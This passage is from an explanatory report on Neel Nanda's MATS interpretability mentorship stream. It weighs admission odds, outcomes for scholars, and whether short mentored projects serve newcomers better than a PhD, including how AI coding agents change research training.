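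Applicants can't weigh those hours against their chances, because neither Nanda nor MATS seems to have published how many people apply to his stream. MATS puts its overall admission rate at about 4–7%. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives figures for eight other interpretability streams in summer 2026, which received applications from 604 people and listed 41, or 6.8%. Most of the 604 had passed earlier screens. Nanda's rate could be higher if the long task puts people off, or lower if his name attracts more applicants.

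Nanda acknowledges other drawbacks. His judgement of applications is still very noisy, despite the effort he puts into it. Some people find the competition in the exploration phase very stressful, although participants are generally friendly and need one another as partners. The lack of structure works badly for some, and people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time. Most events take place between 5pm and 8pm in the UK, which for most of October is midnight to 3am in Singapore. Nanda says people can benefit without attending. That's probably true of the talks, but people who miss most events will have fewer chances to find a good partner for the sprint.

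Another drawback is the wait between the application deadline and the start of the research phase, which was about four months for winter 2026 applicants and more than five for summer 2026 applicants. Most people who do the sprint will have to make other plans.

### What happens to people who stop after the sprint?

People who don't continue past the exploration phase can get more from it than the stipend. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. If that cohort also had about 32 people, 8 of whom continued, then roughly a fifth of those who stopped found another mentor and at least a third got help with a paper, though the two groups may overlap. Those who stop can also apply again.

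One possible mentor is Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who later worked for him at Google DeepMind and is now at Anthropic. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with, though an interview doesn't guarantee a place. Conmy mainly wants people who carry out projects quickly, and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach that speed from scratch. Someone who chose a poor sprint project but executed it well might therefore suit Conmy better than Nanda.

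For some people the main benefit is finding out whether the work suits them. Jay Bailey, who put Nanda's open problems into a spreadsheet, did the winter 2022–23 training but didn't get into the in-person phase. In a testimonial quoted by Rocket and colleagues, Bailey says the process helped in deciding whether to pursue the field long term. MATS chose which testimonials to print, so we can't use them to estimate how many people felt they had wasted their time. But 14 people joined the winter 2023–24 training as auditors, knowing they couldn't progress, which suggests that people valued it for more than the chance of a place.

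### Is the stream still running?

It isn't clear whether Nanda took scholars for the winter 2027 cohort, which begins on 19 January 2027. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, and MATS's announcement of the cohort didn't mention a separate round for his stream. MATS still had a page for the stream that month, with a count of about 60 scholars so far but no dates. Nanda may have skipped the cohort, recruited separately or used the general process.

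That general process has moved a little towards his approach. For winter 2027, MATS gave empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they applied to streams, and individual mentors could add interviews and tests. A coding assessment of three to five hours, which applicants take only after passing the first stage, is still much less like research than spending 12 hours on a problem they chose themselves.

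Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he mentors people mainly through MATS, so anyone hoping to work with him should check that a round is open before starting the task.

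## Do short mentored projects serve newcomers better than long formal training?

Nanda built his stream on a view of how people learn research, which he sets out in his 2025 guide and in interviews. His argument has four premises:

1. Some research skills give quick feedback and others give it slowly, so beginners should start with the quick ones.
2. A real project shows a beginner which knowledge is missing.
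3. Research taste takes a long time to gain but very little time to use, so a mentor can lend it in a weekly meeting.
4. A PhD takes four to six years, and the quality of supervision varies wildly.

Nanda concludes that newcomers should start small projects early, try hard to find a mentor, and treat a PhD as one of several places to find that mentor. In 2025 he joked to 80,000 Hours that the most important thing in his career was not wasting five years on a PhD, but his written advice is milder.

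### Quick skills first

Nanda sorts research skills by their feedback loop, the time between using a skill and finding out whether it worked.

| Feedback arrives within | Skills |
|---|---|
| minutes to hours | writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| days | understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| weeks | choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a direction; spotting a bad idea before spending a project on it |
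| months | coming up with good research ideas |

The rows overlap somewhat. A beginner knows within minutes whether the code ran, but may need many projects to learn to notice when a result doesn't support the conclusion.

This is a sensible order for the first few months, but the same reasoning raises a problem for short programmes. Suppose it takes 20 rounds of feedback to get good at something. That is half a week's work if each round takes an hour, but five years, about the length of a PhD, if each takes three months. A twelve-week research phase gives a scholar only one of these longer rounds. The numbers are crude, because researchers can run projects side by side and learn from other people's. Still, the ranking is a reason to begin with short projects, not evidence that people can skip the long training, so mentors have to teach what scholars don't have time to learn from their own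 projects.

The claim that projects reveal missing knowledge has a similar gap. Somebody who can't get a probe to train will realise they need to learn more about optimisation, and Nanda is happy for them to stop for half a day to do it. But if they compare two prompts using too few samples, they still get a plot and may not notice the mistake. A statistics course or a mentor might have prevented it. Nanda thinks a good mentor points out skills the beginner didn't know were skills.

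### What a mentor adds

Nanda contributes judgement to his scholars' projects. He helps them choose a problem and decide which experiment to run next, looks for flaws in their results, and mentions papers or baselines they have missed. He thinks pressing people to abandon a project that isn't working is one of the most valuable things he does. He doesn't write the scholars' code, and he told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read it either and just hopes it isn't full of bugs.

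Mentors also help in ways that have little to do with research skill. A weekly meeting keeps people accountable. A reference can help them get a job, though Nanda says references are so inflated, especially in the US, that they are mostly useless unless the employer knows the writer.

In *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*, a successful applicant says their project was far too complicated because it involved taking gradients through sparse autoencoders and working out which data was responsible for a result. They wish they had spent two hours on each of four projects and continued the most promising. The applicant could evidently do difficult technical work, but a mentor might have suggested a simpler project in ten minutes. The post also links to open applications for Nanda's MATS 12.0 stream, the cohort after autumn 2026, so he seems to have recruited separately for winter 2027.

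Scholars can rely on a mentor's judgement without developing their own. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda argues that a mentor can substantially speed up learning by supplying "supervised data", though people ultimately learn by doing either way. He suggests that scholars write down their questions before each meeting, predict the mentor's answers and ask about any differences. At ten predictions a week, a scholar would make 120 during the research phase, while finishing perhaps one project.

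But the scholar learns only the mentor's views from those 120 answers. Someone who learned this way from Nanda in early 2024 would probably have picked up his enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, much of which he has since lost.

### How strong is the case against a PhD?

Nanda's main objection to long formal training is that a student could spend those years gaining directly relevant experience in an industry lab. He also thinks pressure to publish discourages academics from admitting the limitations of their work. The pay is generally terrible, and a bad supervisor can make a student miserable. He has heard of supervisors who try to delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them.

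Nanda concedes that PhD students can spend years on a niche topic that no company would fund. They also practice setting their own research agenda, a crucial skill that is harder to learn in industry, where managers often choose the direction. He says a PhD is definitely right for some people and often a good source of mentorship. He thinks differences between individual supervisors and managers usually matter more than the difference between academia and industry.

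Much of his advice is therefore about choosing a supervisor. He advises applicants to talk privately to a supervisor's students, ask how much time the supervisor gives them, and take bad reports seriously. They should be wary of the most famous supervisors, who tend to have the least time. Once enrolled, they should consider other opportunities at least every six months and be willing to leave for a better one. Often they can take a year's leave of absence and return if the new opportunity goes badly.

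This advice weakens his objection to how long a PhD takes. If students can leave whenever they get a better offer, starting a PhD doesn't commit them to four to six years. They give up only what their best alternative would have offered, which may not be much for someone without an offer from a lab or fellowship. Josh Engels, for example, was doing a PhD in interpretability when Nanda persuaded him to leave a few years early and join Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks that was the right decision, but Engels had already done excellent research as a doctoral student and had also been a scholar in Nanda's stream.

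The best case for a PhD comes from researchers whom Nanda respects but doesn't name. They argue that the field needs more people who can lead new research agendas, and that being left alone for a few years can be one of the best ways to learn how. Short programmes do seem to lack this independence, because a scholar whose mentor suggests the problem and says when to abandon it gets little practice in choosing problems or deciding when to drop them.

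MATS seems to accept part of this argument. In August 2026 it launched a Residency of 6 to 24 months because foundational problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work humans can't review, often require years of sustained research. The Residency might give researchers that time outside a university, but applications for its first intake closed only in October, so it has no results yet.

Short AI timelines would be another reason to avoid a PhD. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin found it hard to imagine that a four-to-six-year thesis was the best choice for someone who could get a research job. Nanda replied that it was complicated. He refuses to give his timelines in public. He thinks quite a lot of safety work should be useful if very capable AI arrives soon, but that some should take five years or more to become useful. That leaves room for some people to do PhDs.

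### What happened to people who took the short route?

By mid-2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI labs, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. He says all his recent research-phase scholars have published a co-first-author paper at a top machine learning conference. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of his eight scholars had minimal experience of the field when they started. The median participant in the exploration phase rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

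The beginners' papers are the most impressive of these results, but conference acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which an independent panel would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights. He is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

The figures for the whole programme are similarly encouraging. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS has since reported similar figures.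 When it recruited for summer 2026, it put the share of alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%, and it now gives 75% for people who took part before 2026.

It's less clear how much of this comes from training. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was greater skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three together have more than twice as many mentions as skill, so MATS's comment that connections and credentials dominate is right for the combined count, though not for any single answer. All three help a newcomer, but a stronger CV doesn't make anyone a better researcher.

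The same survey suggests that good papers often take longer than the programme does. Among respondents whose latest cohort was number 8, the most recent, 6 of 33 had a top conference paper, compared with 9 of 30 for cohort 7, 10 of 23 for cohort 6 and 7 of 10 for cohort 5. However, the share was lower for cohort 4, at 3 of 10, and the groups are small. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

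### Would they have succeeded anyway?

All these figures come from Nanda or MATS, and none has a comparison group. Selection alone could explain much of the apparent success. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. If 200 of those applicants would have built careers in AI safety without any help, and the selectors found 90 of them, then 75% of the 120 scholars would end up in the field even if the programme had no effect.

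Applications predict mentors' ratings poorly, so selection is probably not that accurate and MATS probably does help. But whether people work in AI safety depends partly on whether they want to, and most applicants presumably already want to.

The scholars' estimates don't settle the comparison with a PhD either. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment, 13% said independent research with a mentor, and 13% said taking classes. So participants who say that Nanda's exploration phase was twice as valuable as the alternative are probably comparing it with five weeks of activities like these.

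Many scholars also combine the two routes. In that cohort, 48% were studying for a degree and another 10% already had a PhD, so we can't credit their later success to the short programme alone.

The short route is also longer than it looks. Nanda's winter 2026 scholars spent about six months in the programme, including the exploration and research phases. Many of his scholars then take an optional extension of 3 to 12 months to finish their paper and sometimes write a second, for a total of 9 to 18 months. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants. Some people also do more than one programme. In one outside count of 218 MATS alumni, 45 had done another fellowship before or after MATS. Even 18 months is far less than four to six years, but adding a two-year Residency would bring the total time in training to three and a half years.

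Nanda's own career is weak evidence for the route. He had short mentored placements before joining Anthropic, including three internships at different labs in one year. But he thinks people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He was about the fourth person on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had more than 25 people by mid-2025.

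Early MATS scholars had some of the same luck. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Today's newcomers face much more competition, so the careers of the first few cohorts may not predict theirs well.

### What if there is no mentor?

Nanda's argument is weakest for people who don't yet have a mentor, and he wrote most of the guide for them. They still get quick feedback on their code, but they have to learn the slow skills by trial and error, and most can't count on finding a mentor through MATS.

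Nanda suggests emailing a paper's first author or someone who recently joined a research team, because these people are more likely to have time. In a good email, the sender shows that they have engaged with the recipient's work, ideally by building on it, and asks for something small, such as a chat about a paper.

Collaborators are easier to find than mentors and may be nearly as useful. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. But those peers had all been good enough to get into MATS, and an online group of beginners may be less helpful. For someone who can find neither collaborators nor a mentor, a PhD with an attentive supervisor could easily be better than working alone. If mentorship matters most, as Nanda believes, such supervision is a good reason to accept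 a PhD place.

### Engineering and depth

Another objection is that the guide doesn't teach enough engineering, and Nanda agrees. He says his curriculum is often good enough for academic labs, but most industry labs expect significantly more because researchers there share a large codebase with hundreds of other people. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team doesn't hire researchers who otherwise seem promising.

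Some alumni noticed the same drawback. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine learning job. This is a better argument for spending some time in an engineering job than for doing a PhD, where Nanda thinks engineering is also often hard to learn.

Beginners also tend to become confident about a research direction before they can recognise a bad one. Nanda warns about this himself, and thinks it is useful to be wrong about a favourite idea once or twice. A mistake like this in a mini-project takes up only five days, whereas a PhD student with a lot of freedom might lose a year to one. But somebody who always moves on after a week or two may never find out whether a difficult idea would have worked with six months of effort, and Nanda's default of switching projects after each sprint makes this more likely.

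### Should beginners still practise coding first?

AI systems now write most research code, so newcomers might reasonably wonder why they should start by practising coding. Liu (2026) reports in *The Rise of AI-Native Researchers* that high-school students now program by telling an AI agent what they want, and argues that knowledge of syntax is becoming obsolete. In 2025 Nanda expected senior engineering skills, such as working in a large, complex codebase, to remain useful for much longer than basic ones. He doesn't seem to have said publicly in 2026 whether his ranking of skills has changed.

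AI weakens the case for practising syntax more than it weakens the case for starting with quick skills. Interpreting a single result is also a quick skill, and a researcher who can't do it won't notice when an agent has run the wrong experiment. *The Land and the Edge*, a researcher's account of a year with the coding agent Claude Code, similarly describes AI as good at extending, replicating and evaluating existing work, while researchers provide context, check the output and identify the right questions. It predicts that this division of work will shift as models improve.

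AI could also help people learn the slow skills sooner. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who describes getting a first answer to a new question from Claude Code and a few days of computing time, with almost no human effort. If a first answer takes two working days instead of ten, a beginner can test ten ideas in a month instead of two. This makes short projects more attractive, because a few months would include many more chances to find out which ideas were good, provided the beginner can tell a real answer from a bug.

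The same change could make mentors harder to find. Papailiopoulos used to run these quick tests personally or ask a student to do them, and no longer needs anyone else's time for them. Supervisors like this have one less reason to take on a beginner. Nanda's stream is less vulnerable, because his scholars run their own projects and he supervises partly for enjoyment. Newcomers who hope to earn a mentor's time by running experiments may increasingly need to bring a good question as well.
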